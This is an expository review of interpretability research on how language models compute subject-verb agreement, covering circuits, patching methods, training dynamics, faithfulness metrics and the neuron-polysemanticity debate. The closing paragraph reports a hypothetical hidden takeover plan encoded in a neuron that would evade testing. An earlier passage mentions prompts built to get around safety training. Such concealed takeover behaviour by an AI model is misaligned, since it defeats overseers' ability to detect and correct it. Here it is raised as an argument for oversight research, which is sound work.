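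"Opposition" is also misleading for some of these components. The proportional head in the table always supports the right verb, yet its negative slope would make it count as a counterweight. The same may be true of the name backups, which together favour the right name even in the intact model. A negative slope means that a head contributes less when the main heads contribute more, which is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's idea that later heads do less of a task when an earlier one has already done it.

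The two accounts differ in what a compact explanation must include. If the response is proportional, one extra number for each compensating head predicts what happens after full or partial removal, and an experimenter could estimate that number without removing anything. Ahmad and colleagues could even roughly predict the size of the slopes from the models' weights alone. True backups would require a separate description of when each one switches on. Under either account, a description that lists only the main head is wrong about ablation. In the example, it predicts that the gap will fall to 1.0, but the gap falls to 2.6.

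### From names to verbs

None of the experiments on backup heads described here isolates agreement. Wang and colleagues documented the heads on names, and later studies used names, facts, repeated sequences and ordinary text. Ordinary text contains verbs, but we can learn little about them from an average over all tokens. Some functions may also have no backup. Rushing and Nanda informally observed that heads that attend to the previous token do not seem to undergo self-repair.

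Some findings on agreement are consistent with self-repair. The small drops in GPT-2 Medium could come from circuits that take over for one another. The neurons that Mueller and colleagues found to favour the wrong verb could offset those that favour the right one, though they may have unrelated functions.

A direct test requires a model with a known main head for agreement and a weaker second one, such as the pair Yao and colleagues found in pythia-1b. An experimenter could move the main head's output in small steps from its singular value to its plural value and measure the second head's contribution in each sentence. If the second head's support for the original verb increased steadily, that would indicate a counterweight, while a sudden jump would indicate a backup. If its contribution stayed the same, the two heads would be adding their signals.

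## Searching for the smallest sufficient circuit

Researchers can also look for the fewest components that are enough to produce agreement. They usually estimate every component's effect, keep the components with the largest estimated effects, and test whether those are sufficient.

### Ranking the components

Patching components one at a time takes a separate run for each, which is slow in a model with more than a hundred thousand neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients. A component's gradient is the rate at which the output changes when its activation changes slightly:

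estimated effect = (value on the other sentence − value on this sentence) × gradient

The estimate fails when the response is not a straight line. Suppose the preference for a plural verb rises one for one with a neuron's activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays level. The neuron's value is 3 after a plural subject and 0 after a singular one. Patching in the 0 lowers the preference by 1, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. Integrated gradients, a slower method, averages the gradient over points between the two values. With ten points evenly spaced from 0.3 to 3.0, three fall on the slope, so the average gradient is 0.3 and the estimate is −0.9.

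Relevance patching needs only one gradient calculation. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) treats each non-linear step as multiplication by a fixed number, chosen to give the right output on the current sentence. In the example, an input of 3 gives an output of 1, so the multiplier is 1/3. The estimated effect of changing the input to 0 is then −1, which is correct. The method is still an approximation. Changing the input to 2 would have no effect, but the estimate would be −1/3. But on the task with two names, its estimates for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large had a correlation of 0.956 with the results of real patching, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching.

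A ranking also needs a cut-off. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) kept the fewest top-ranked connections that preserved at least 80 per cent of a model's performance. This gives the shortest sufficient list from one ranking. A smaller set could exist, but there are too many possible sets to test them all. The ranking can also miss backups, because it scores components in the intact model.

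### Features and neurons in Pythia-70M

Marks and colleagues searched for agreement circuits in Pythia-70M, a transformer with 70 million parameters. They used features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

activation = f₁ × pattern 1 + f₂ × pattern 2 + … + constant + error

On any one input, most of the numbers f are zero. The dictionaries had 64 times as many patterns as the activations had entries. The error is the part of the activations that the patterns miss, which was between 1 and 15 per cent of the variance. The researchers allowed error terms into the circuit alongside the features.

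Averaged over four types of sentence, fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's agreement, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Ablating a few features also eliminated agreement, which otherwise required ablating hundreds of neurons.

The comparison somewhat favours features, because an error term is a whole vector and can carry far more information than one neuron. Removing the error terms in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The test also left the earliest layers intact, because components there respond to particular words and the test sentences used different words.

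The 86-part circuit that the researchers labelled by hand has a faithfulness of 0.21 and contains two pathways for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like does". In the first, features in the word embeddings and MLPs detect whether "athlete" is singular or plural and promote matching verb forms in general. The second begins the same way, but then features that detect the start of a phrase or clause move this information to the end of the relative clause, where the model predicts the verb.

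This circuit overlapped a good deal with the one for prepositional phrases and less with the circuits for adjacent subjects and verbs. This fits the two patterns across layers that Finlayson and colleagues found in GPT-2. The two pathways are easy to understand, but they account for only about a fifth of the behaviour.

Explaining agreement still took many neurons with a better ranking method. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues repeated the search on Pythia-70M with relevance patching, about 100 features again explained most of the model's agreement behavior, while it took roughly 1,500 neurons to explain half.

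### A different kind of neuron

Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons used the wrong neurons. Those studies treated each entry of the vector that an MLP adds to the residual stream as a neuron. A single neuron inside the MLP can change every entry of that vector, so it can look like thousands of weak ones.

In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits of inner neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of output entries. When relevance patching was also used, about 200 inner neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on the same four types of sentence, roughly matching sparse autoencoder features. The difference in circuit size was about as large in Gemma 2 2B.

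The figure of 200 covers only part of the computation, because the search was restricted to MLP neurons and left the attention heads active. The figure also counts a neuron once for each word where it matters.

A small circuit can still be hard to interpret. The researchers examined a circuit of 500 neurons for "The secretaries near the cars". Neurons in the middle layers registered the subject's number at "secretaries" and "near", and neurons in the last layers registered the verb's number at "cars". One neuron responded to plural nouns in several languages. Another was harder to summarize because it responded to the end of English phrases like "Chen and Sandino" and, with the opposite sign, to plural verbs and nouns in other languages.

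Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections between them to pass 80 per cent faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### How the circuit changes during training

Pythia's developers saved copies of the models throughout training, so researchers can follow a circuit as it forms. Yao and colleagues did this for pythia-1b and for ten training runs of the smaller pythia-410m, each with a different random seed. They used pairs of sentence openings like "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", and counted a pair as correct only if the model chose the right verb for both.

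Up to step 512 of 143,000, every model got less than 2 per cent of the pairs right, because they all preferred singular verbs whatever the subject. By step 2,000, pythia-1b got 99.0 per cent right and the median for the smaller models was 96.9 per cent. Accuracy then stayed fairly level, ending at 94.8 per cent for pythia-1b and a median of 91.7 per cent for the smaller models. The remaining errors came from sentences with attractors.

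Meanwhile, the mechanism kept changing. At each stage, the researchers ranked the MLP neurons at the subject by relevance patching and estimated how many top-ranked neurons it took for necessity and sufficiency to both reach 50 per cent. They also scored each attention head at the last word before the verb by its necessity or sufficiency, whichever was lower. The table shows the results for pythia-1b. L13H7 means head 7 in layer 13, counting from zero.

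| Training step | Subject neurons needed | L15H7 | L15H2 | L13H7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4% | 30.7% | Under 4% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

Yao and colleagues call the early mechanism diffuse, although its 555 neurons are only about 0.4 per cent of the model's MLP neurons. Many of the same neurons remained important as training continued, but their effect took a different route through the model. All 21 neurons in the set at step 18,000 had been among the 42 at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in the final set. The researchers traced the route by patching a neuron, then repeating the patch while blocking one attention head from passing on the change. Most of the neurons' effect went through L15H7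 early in training and through L13H7 by the end.

The head scores also suggest that the heads in pythia-1b mostly add their signals rather than back one another up. At the final step, the scores of the top five heads add up to 94 per cent. In the earlier example of two heads that compensate for each other, removing each one separately accounted for only 1.4 of a gap of 3.0, or 47 per cent. The evidence is only suggestive, because the sum counts a signal twice if it passes through two heads, which could hide some compensation.

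### Ten runs, ten circuits

The same pattern appeared in most of the smaller models, but the details varied widely. The eight of ten runs that went smoothly needed between 345 and 766 subject neurons at step 2,000 and between 6 and 58 at the end. In two of these eight, the number fell to about 23 and then more than doubled.

The other two runs had sudden setbacks in training. One kept its ability to do agreement, but the 30 neurons it needed at the end included none of the 12 it had relied on at step 50,000. The other lost much of its agreement ability late in training and relearned it with 255 neurons, only one of which had been in its earlier set of 35. So a model can replace all the neurons behind a behaviour while the behaviour hardly changes.

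The leading head changed in six of the ten runs. The new leading head was in an earlier layer in three of them, a later layer in two and the same layer in one. The leading head's final score ranged from 32 to 88 per cent and was below 50 per cent in three runs. Models with the same design can therefore differ in whether they rely mainly on one head, so a finding about one trained model may not hold for another.

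Tigges and colleagues had already followed circuits through training on four tasks, including agreement, in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They treated whole heads and whole MLPs as the components. They found that larger models had larger circuits, that a circuit's size could fluctuate considerably, and that its components sometimes changed late in training. They also report that the underlying algorithm stayed the same, but their evidence for this is from the task with two names.

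They describe agreement as depending mainly on MLPs, with little activity in the attention heads. This seems to conflict with the importance of L13H7, but both can be true, because moving one piece of information from the subject to the verb may take only one head, while many MLPs process it before and after.

Why circuits shrink is unknown. Yao and colleagues suggest that a model first assembles a circuit from whatever features help, which then serves as a scaffold for a more specialised one. They leave testing this to future work.

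### Eighteen neurons and one head

Yao and colleagues built a circuit by hand for the final version of pythia-1b. They started with neurons that ranked highly by relevance patching and added a few that another method picked out. They then removed the three least important of these 21 candidates, leaving a circuit of 18 neurons and the attention head L13H7. They do not claim that this circuit is the smallest or best possible, but all 18 neurons rank in the top 35 by both relevance patching and integrated gradients, so the hand selection did not depend on neurons that either method ranked low.

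The circuit works in three steps:

1. Ten neurons at the subject, in layers 1 to 12, respond to plural nouns. One has an average activation of 3.31 for plural nouns and about −0.10 for both singular nouns and words that are not nouns.
2. L13H7 carries the number to the last word before the verb.
3. Eight neurons there, in layers 14 and 15, adjust the scores of the verb forms. Three support the correct form and five oppose it.

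The first ten neurons barely activate for singular subjects, so the circuit marks only the plural, much like the LSTM that used singular verbs by default. The five opposing neurons resemble those Mueller and colleagues found in other models. Ablating all five increased the agreement gap by about a quarter.

Ablating the circuit lowers the intact model's gap of 3.48 to 0.76, so

necessity = (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 2.72 / 3.48 = 78%

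Patching the circuit with its values from the source sentence takes the gap to −2.29, so

sufficiency = (3.48 − (−2.29)) / (3.48 − (−3.48)) = 5.77 / 6.96 = 83%

In the intact model, the right verb is typically about 32 times as likely as the wrong one. Without the circuit, it is still about twice as likely. With the circuit patched, the other verb becomes about ten times as likely as the original right one.

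Most of this effect comes from the head, which alone has a necessity of 67 per cent and a sufficiency of 68 per cent. The 18 neurons add 11 points to necessity and 15 to sufficiency. When the researchers instead used every MLP neuron in the same layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many, necessity rose only to 83 per cent and sufficiency to 88 per cent.

The head's signal is also simple, in that a single direction in its output controls agreement. The output at each word consists of 256 numbers, and the researchers trained a method to find this direction. Patching only the output's position along it gave a sufficiency of 71 per cent, slightly more than patching the whole head. Patching the other 255 dimensions gave −3 per cent, which means it pushed the model very slightly away from the other sentence's answer.

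Yao and colleagues state that the circuit is only part of the agreement mechanism. L15H2 still carries some of the signal, as do neurons at the preposition, from which L13H7 also reads. The circuit also omits the layer 0 MLP. Ablating that MLP at the subject damaged the model's predictions so badly that the researchers could not isolate its role in agreement. They think the model may first compute the subject's number there, in which case the circuit only transports that information.

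The 83 per cent figure comes from patching, during which the rest of the model keeps working normally and can supply everything else the circuit needs. The figure therefore does not measure faithfulness. The researchers avoided a faithfulness test because it is hard to define what lies outside such a circuit. They did replace all the other MLP activations in the same layers and positions with values from sentences whose subject had the opposite number, and the gap barely changed, from 3.48 to 3.54. But they left the other attention heads untouched.

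### Where it transfers and where it fails

The researchers chose the circuit using only sentences with a prepositional phrase, then tested it on others:

| Sentence | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| The guard | 67% | 78% |
| 80 sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

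The Wikipedia sentences are the least artificial, though the researchers wrote the versions with the opposite grammatical number themselves and changed past-tense verbs to the present. The circuit also worked with 13 new subject nouns (82 per cent sufficiency) and 36 new pairs of verb forms (85 per cent).

Many earlier experiments could not rule out that the model simply copies the number of the first noun. Adding an opening phrase tests this. In "At the office, the guard near the doctors", the subject, "guard", is neither the first noun nor the last. The model still made the verb agree with the subject, with an average gap of 4.33, and the circuit's sufficiency was 85 per cent. Copying the first noun's number cannot explain this agreement, because the first noun was singular in all of these sentences while the subject was sometimes singular and sometimes plural.

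The circuit failed when an adverb came before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The intact model handled these sentences well, with gaps of 3.70 and −3.87, but patching the circuit only lowered the gap to 0.56:

sufficiency = (3.70 − 0.56) / (3.70 − (−3.87)) = 3.14 / 7.57 = 42%

The patched model therefore still preferred the original verb on average. By contrast, sufficiency was 88 per cent with a longer phrase before the verb, as in "The guard near the respected senior doctors". The researchers suggest that the neurons that adjust the verb scores may be specific to predictions made just after a noun phrase, and that other neurons do this after an adverb. If so, pythia-1b has several ways of reading out the subject's number, and the circuit includes only one of them.

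Swapping activations between sentence types revealed a second weakness. Activations from sentences with relative clauses had a sufficiency of at least 90 per cent in simple sentences like "The guard", but activations from simple sentences reached only 53 to 59 per cent in sentences with relative clauses. The model seems to use the same components for both types, but not with exactly the same activations.

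### Other models and languages

A similar arrangement exists in at least one other model. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, patched components of Gemma 2B on sentences like "The executive that embarrassed the manager has". One attention head at the last word had the largest effect. It is also head 7 in layer 13, but this is a coincidence because the two models were trained separately. Its output separates singular from plural subjects along one direction, and a few MLP neurons respond to that signal. The most influential neuron promotes "are" and "were" when its value is positive, and "is" and "has" when it is negative.

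The researchers found that the model uses the same head and a similar set of later MLPs in Spanish. They took the number direction from 50 English examples and added it to the head's output on Spanish sentences with singular subjects, which made the model switch to plural verbs. Subtracting it from the head's output on sentences with plural subjects made the model switch to singular verbs. The model's other top predictions stayed mostly the same, so the direction seems to represent number in a form the model uses for both languages.

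In Gemma, as in pythia-1b, one late head carries most of the signal along a single direction to a few neurons that determine the verb form. But the evidence comes from individual components and one direction, so it does not show how much of the model's agreement behavior these parts could sustain together.

Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, compared 29 languages in six models. Their prompts had the form "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he", translated into each language. They patched each attention head, measured how far this restored the right verb ending, and correlated the resulting maps of head importance between languages. Among the languages that mark agreement on the verb, the correlation averaged 0.59 but varied widely between pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.32.

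On a broader measure, languages such as Chinese and Swedish, which do not mark agreement in these contexts, had much less in common with the others. In all six models, English, which marks agreement only in forms like "speaks", was closer to the agreeing languages when the verb needed that ending. The shared heads therefore seem to respond to the need for agreement, not just to the layout of the prompt.

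In one model, BLOOM, the overlap between languages tended to grow during training. Additional training to follow instructions made no consistent difference in the five models tested.

This is good evidence that models reuse some of the same heads across languages, but it is little evidence about the size of the circuit. Gidi and colleagues did not examine MLPs, included only examples the model got right, and used prompts that resemble a grammar exercise more than ordinary text. They also report that shared heads distribute their attention similarly across languages, with an average similarity of 0.93, but they divided each prompt into only three parts (the pronoun, the verb's base form and everything else), so heads with different functions could still look alike.

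### Models, training or methods

Earlier studies reported that agreement was spread over many neurons. The sizes in this section are much smaller, but they also differ from one another:

| Study | Model | Components counted | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Pythia-70M | Entries of activation vectors | About 1,500 | Half of agreement (faithfulness) |
| Marks and colleagues | Pythia-70M | Features and error terms | Under 100 | Most of agreement (faithfulness) |
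| Arora and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Inner MLP neurons | About 200 | Nearly all (faithfulness) |
| Yao and colleagues | pythia-1b | Inner MLP neurons and a head | 19 | 78% necessity, 83% sufficiency |

Method is the best-supported explanation for the differences in circuit size, because two of the comparisons hold the model fixed. In Pythia-70M, switching from neurons to features made the circuit at least 15 times smaller, and in Llama, switching from output entries to inner neurons made it about 100 times smaller. Finlayson and colleagues and Mueller and colleagues both counted entries of the residual stream, which are more like output entries than inner neurons. The choice of test also matters. The circuit of 19 components was never tested with the rest of the model ablated, so it can't be called ten times more compact than the one in Llama.

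The number of subject neurons also changes during training. With the method fixed, it fell about 18-fold in pythia-1b between step 2,000 and the end. But training length cannot easily explain the 1,500 neurons in Pythia-70M, which was trained for as many steps as pythia-1b. Pythia-70M may be unrepresentative, because Tigges and colleagues found that it was the weakest of the Pythia models they tested and the only one whose agreement clearly got worse towards the end of training.

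Models also differ from one training run to another, as the ten runs of pythia-410m show. Lepori and colleagues found one important set of neurons in GPT-2 Small but not in GPT-2 Medium. Some of that difference could be variation between runs, but we can't tell with only one trained model of each size.

Applying both methods to the same models would help separate these explanations. A researcher could count inner neurons in GPT-2 and residual-stream entries in pythia-1b, using the same threshold for both. The second count would probably be large, because a signal along one direction, such as L13H7's, is usually spread thinly over the stream's 2,048 entries.

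## What the unexplained remainder consists of

Ablating the 19-component circuit in pythia-1b removes 78 per cent of the agreement gap. The remaining 22 per cent could consist of thousands of tiny contributions, a few sizeable parts that the circuit omits, or partly of side effects of the measurement.

### An idealised long tail

Suppose 10,000 components contribute to a behaviour, and the i-th largest contributes in proportion to 1/i. The second contributes half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. The top n components then supply

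share(n) = (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10,000)

| Share of the effect | Components needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 75 |
| 80% | 1,400 |
| 90% | 3,800 |
| 99% | 9,100 |

If the whole effect is an agreement gap of 3.0, the first component adds 0.31, the 75th adds 0.004 and the 1,400th adds 0.0002. Ablating the 1,400th alone would have no detectable effect, but the components ranked below it together supply a fifth of the gap.

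This is an illustration, not a measurement of any model, and the counts are sensitive to its assumptions. If contributions fell as 1/i² instead, three components would supply 80 per cent of the total and 60 would supply 99 per cent. With the original 1/i rule but 100,000 components, it would take 8,900 of them to reach 80 per cent.

Agreement in pythia-1b does not follow the 1/i curve. One head supplies most of the circuit's effect, and using every MLP neuron in the same layers and positions recovers only 5 of the missing 22 points, so the other 17 must come from elsewhere. Some of those probably belong to sizeable parts that Yao and colleagues knew they had left out, such as a second attention head and neurons at the preposition. The obvious first step is to add those parts. Whatever is still missing after that has at least five possible explanations.

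### Narrow heuristics for rare cases

The remainder could be a collection of small skills, each useful in only a few sentences. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that everything a network learns comes in such pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm or some other basic skill, and a network either has it or lacks it.

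Their aim was to explain why a language model's loss falls so regularly as the model grows. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. They assume that networks learn the most often used quanta first, and that the k-th quantum is useful with a frequency of

frequency(k) ∝ 1 / k^(α+1)

If each quantum saves the same amount of loss whenever it applies, a model with the first n quanta still suffers the loss that all the later ones would have saved. Adding up their frequencies gives

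loss(n) − lowest possible loss ∝ 1 / n^α

Across six Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues estimated α at about 0.083. With that exponent, halving the avoidable loss would take about 4,200 times as many quanta, so the tail would be extremely long.

The theory worked well on an artificial task made up of 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a network had to report whether three particular bits contained an odd number of ones. The network learned individual subtasks abruptly, while its average loss fell smoothly.

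The evidence from language is weaker. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped them by their gradients, assuming that similar gradients indicate a shared mechanism. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. Group sizes fell with a slope of about −1.24, compared with a predicted −1.08, but the uncertainty is at least 0.2. The method also assigns each token to one quantum, but the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes, which suggests most depend on several quanta. The researchers say discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption and a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

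Later work keeps parts of the theory and changes others. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the power law from how training data cluster, but suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) keeps the idea that skills are discrete, but reports that the original model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the theory to limited data, where repeating text adds no new rare skills.

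This concerns language as a whole. If agreement were a single quantum, the long tail would consist of the model's other knowledge, and none of it would contribute to the agreement gap. The best hint that agreement involves several quanta is that the circuit in pythia-1b works poorly when an adverb comes before the verb, possibly because other neurons adjust the verb scores there.

A researcher could test this explanation by ablating small groups of the leftover components on many varied sentences. If the components are narrow heuristics, ablating each group should have a large effect in a few contexts that a person can describe, such as after "police", and almost none elsewhere. Components for rarer contexts should also appear later in training. A small effect on every sentence would count against the explanation.

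### Irregularity in the language

English subject-verb agreement has exceptions. "The team is" and "the team are" are both correct, "a number of people are" has a plural verb after a singular noun, and "ten dollars is enough" has a singular verb after a plural noun. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) makes the broader claim in its title and considers what it means for evaluating language models. If that claim is right, even a perfect model of English would leave an unexplained remainder when researchers compared its behavior with a rule.

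For example, suppose writers follow "the team" with "is" 80 per cent of the time and "are" 20 per cent. A model that matched them exactly would have a gap of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. This is below the usual 3.0 because the model has correctly learned how writers use one word, but someone might attribute the shortfall to a weak agreement mechanism.

Models have learned only some of these patterns. The ones Arehalli and Linzen tested behaved like people on "the boy or the girls" but not on "the gang on the motorcycles".

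However, irregular nouns cannot explain much of the remainder in pythia-1b, because the circuit was incomplete even on sentences like "The guard near the doctors", where every noun is regular. The circuit's necessity was 78 per cent on those sentences and 73 per cent on sentences from Wikipedia, and irregular subjects could account for at most part of that difference.

This explanation would have strong support if some components mattered mainly after irregular subjects and their effects tracked how often writers use a plural verb after each subject. Such components should also appear in separately trained models, since the models all learn a language that contains these exceptions.

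### Description in the wrong units

A simple mechanism can look complicated if researchers describe it in unsuitable units. For example, circuits for agreement became about 100 times smaller when researchers switched from the output entries of MLPs to their inner neurons. Whether better units could shrink the remainder further depends partly on what individual neurons represent, which researchers debated in late 2026.

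Many neurons seem to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. If this is right, researchers need something like a sparse autoencoder to separate the concepts before they can describe a mechanism briefly.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that this view is mostly wrong. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped establish it. A famous neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes, which both contain. In a language model, a neuron that detected "iy" grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". On this account, most neurons that look polysemantic have branched out from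 one concept to related ones.

A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B split each neuron into two halves, its positive activations and its negative ones, and counted them separately. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of these halves have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. The figures depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the audit includes.

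In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested neurons in a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Ablating the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations on each input raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of neurons. Using only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. It could also simulate the neuron's strong activations well enough to undo 73 per cent of the reversible damage from ablating it.

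These results also leave something unexplained. Loss falls very slowly as models grow, so an increase of 2.9 per cent is equivalent to removing about 30 per cent of a model's parameters on the Pythia scaling curve, although the curve may differ for Qwen. Even for strong activations, which are the easiest to describe, the descriptions miss 27 per cent of the restorable effect.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" in two unrelated contexts, a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and a prompt about who wrote one of the Gospels. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases sampled. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons,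 but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A distributed mechanism can therefore be understandable piece by piece, even if the full description is long.

Critics question the definitions and the test data. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that the essay defines single-meaning neurons too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi points out that the figures of 1.7 per cent of neurons in 2023 and 90 per cent now are not directly comparable.

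The 2023 figure was for GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a sample of 500 neurons from the same model. Most of the rise therefore seems to come from new tools and criteria rather than newer models.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a LessWrong post, argues that the results depend on which texts the researchers used. It proposes testing on gibberish, new patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, and prompts designed to get around safety training.

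If Cammarata is right, the wrong-units explanation becomes less plausible for the remainder in recent agreement circuits, because these circuits already use inner neurons. The long tail of weakly contributing neurons would then be a property of the model rather than a result of the units chosen to describe it. The wrong-units explanation would gain support if someone found a few new units, each describable in one line, that could replace thousands of neurons in the same model on the same test. Sparse autoencoders have not achieved this for agreement, since Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons are about as small as circuits made of autoencoder features.

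### Contributions that cancel

The remainder is a net figure, so it can be the sum of much larger contributions that partly cancel. Some components do push the model away from the correct verb, including five of the neurons in the pythia-1b circuit.

Two networks could each have 10,000 components outside the main circuit that together add 0.6 to the agreement gap. In the first, each component adds 0.00006. In the second, 5,030 components each add 0.01 and 4,970 each subtract 0.01, perhaps as side effects of unrelated functions. Ablating all 10,000 would lower the gap by 0.6 in both networks.

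Ablating a random half distinguishes the two networks. It always lowers the gap by 0.3 in the first network, while in the second it lowers the gap by 0.3 on average with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the gap rises more than a quarter of the time. Repeating the ablation with different random halves would show whether a remainder consists of many weak contributions that all support the gap or of contributions that oppose one another. A single large ablation cannot show this. When Yao and colleagues replaced the other MLP activations around their circuit with values for the opposite grammatical number, the gap barely moved, but those neurons could either have no effect or have effects that cancel.

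Errors can also cancel when scores are averaged across sentences. If a circuit reproduces 160 per cent of the full model's preference on one sentence and 14 per cent on another, its average is 87 per cent, even though it matches the model poorly on both. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found this problem in Wang and colleagues' circuit for choosing between two names, which matched GPT-2 on average but not on many individual prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of per cent.

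Scores that extreme can arise when the full model has almost no preference between the two names. If the full model's outputs for the names differ by 0.01 and the circuit's differ by 2.0, the circuit scores 20,000 per cent. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

### The choice of ablation and metric

Part of the remainder may come from the test itself. Miller and colleagues list six choices that go into a faithfulness test:

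- how finely to divide the model into components
- whether to ablate a component's whole output or only what it passes to particular later components (an edge)
- which replacement values to use
- at which words to ablate
- whether to remove the signal from a normal run or restore it in an altered one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

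The circuit of Wang and colleagues scored 87 per cent in its original test. Its scores were substantially higher when Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of whole outputs. Scores fell when the replacement values came from individual prompts instead of an average, and fell again when the ablation covered every word. Across combinations of these choices, scores ranged from below zero to above 100 per cent. The version that best matched the original hypothesis, with edges ablated at specific words, had a median score well above 100 per cent.

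A circuit's score also depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's preferences on two prompts are 4.0 and 1.0, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 90 per cent, but calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 112.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second gives their circuit a substantially higher score.

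These choices also affect which components belong in the circuit. Miller and colleagues showed this with tiny transformers that other researchers had built from known programs rather than trained. One calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". It has a connection that carries only each character's position, which is the same for every input. The connection seems irrelevant if its signal is replaced with the value from another input, because nothing changes, but essential if the signal is replaced with zero, because the program breaks. Three automatic search methods had appeared to miss parts of the correct circuit, but they found it perfectly once the reference circuit was defined using the same kind of ablation as the searches.

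Subject-verb agreement has a similar ambiguity. A model must represent that a verb comes next before it can choose between "is" and "are". Swapping activations between "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet" preserves that information, so the components that carry it do not count towards the circuit. Setting activations to zero would destroy it, and the same components would become part of the unexplained remainder. Neither result is wrong, because the two tests define different tasks.

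A researcher could check whether the remainder comes from the method by testing one fixed circuit in many reasonable ways. The remainder should shrink, vanish or change sign as the test changes if it comes from the method, and keep involving the same components if it is real. For agreement, this explanation and the wrong-units one are better supported than the others, because researchers have already shown that changing the measurement or the units can change a circuit's score or size severalfold in the same model.

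### Does 80 per cent of an effect count as an explanation?

Suppose a short rule accounts for 80 per cent of a behaviour and the remainder is real. On one view, successful science usually looks like this. The ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, but it predicts the pressure of air very well under everyday conditions, and a list of every molecule's position would explain less.

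An idealised account may also apply to more than one model. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes describing one model from finding regularities across models. Trott studied attention heads that attend to the previous token, using nine training runs for each of four sizes of Pythia. These heads consistently emerged around step 1,000 of training, but their positions in the network varied much more. The ten runs of pythia-410m likewise ended with different agreement circuits. Some of what a short account leaves out may therefore be an accident of a single training run, which a general theory should ignore.

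However, physicists know that the ideal gas law fails at high pressure and near the point where a gas condenses, while a figure of 80 per cent doesn't show where the rule fails. The rule could supply 2.4 of a gap of 3.0 on every sentence, which would still make the right verb 11 times as likely as the wrong one. Or it could work perfectly on four sentences out of five and not at all on the fifth. The circuit in pythia-1b is between these two cases. Its sufficiency is above 80 per cent on most of the constructions tested but only 42 per cent after an adverb.

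The opposing view is that safety requires guarantees, which an average cannot provide. Hindustan Times reports Nanda's worry that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. Nanda's deliberately absurd example is a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. Tests of that neuron on ordinary text would never reveal its role in the plan.

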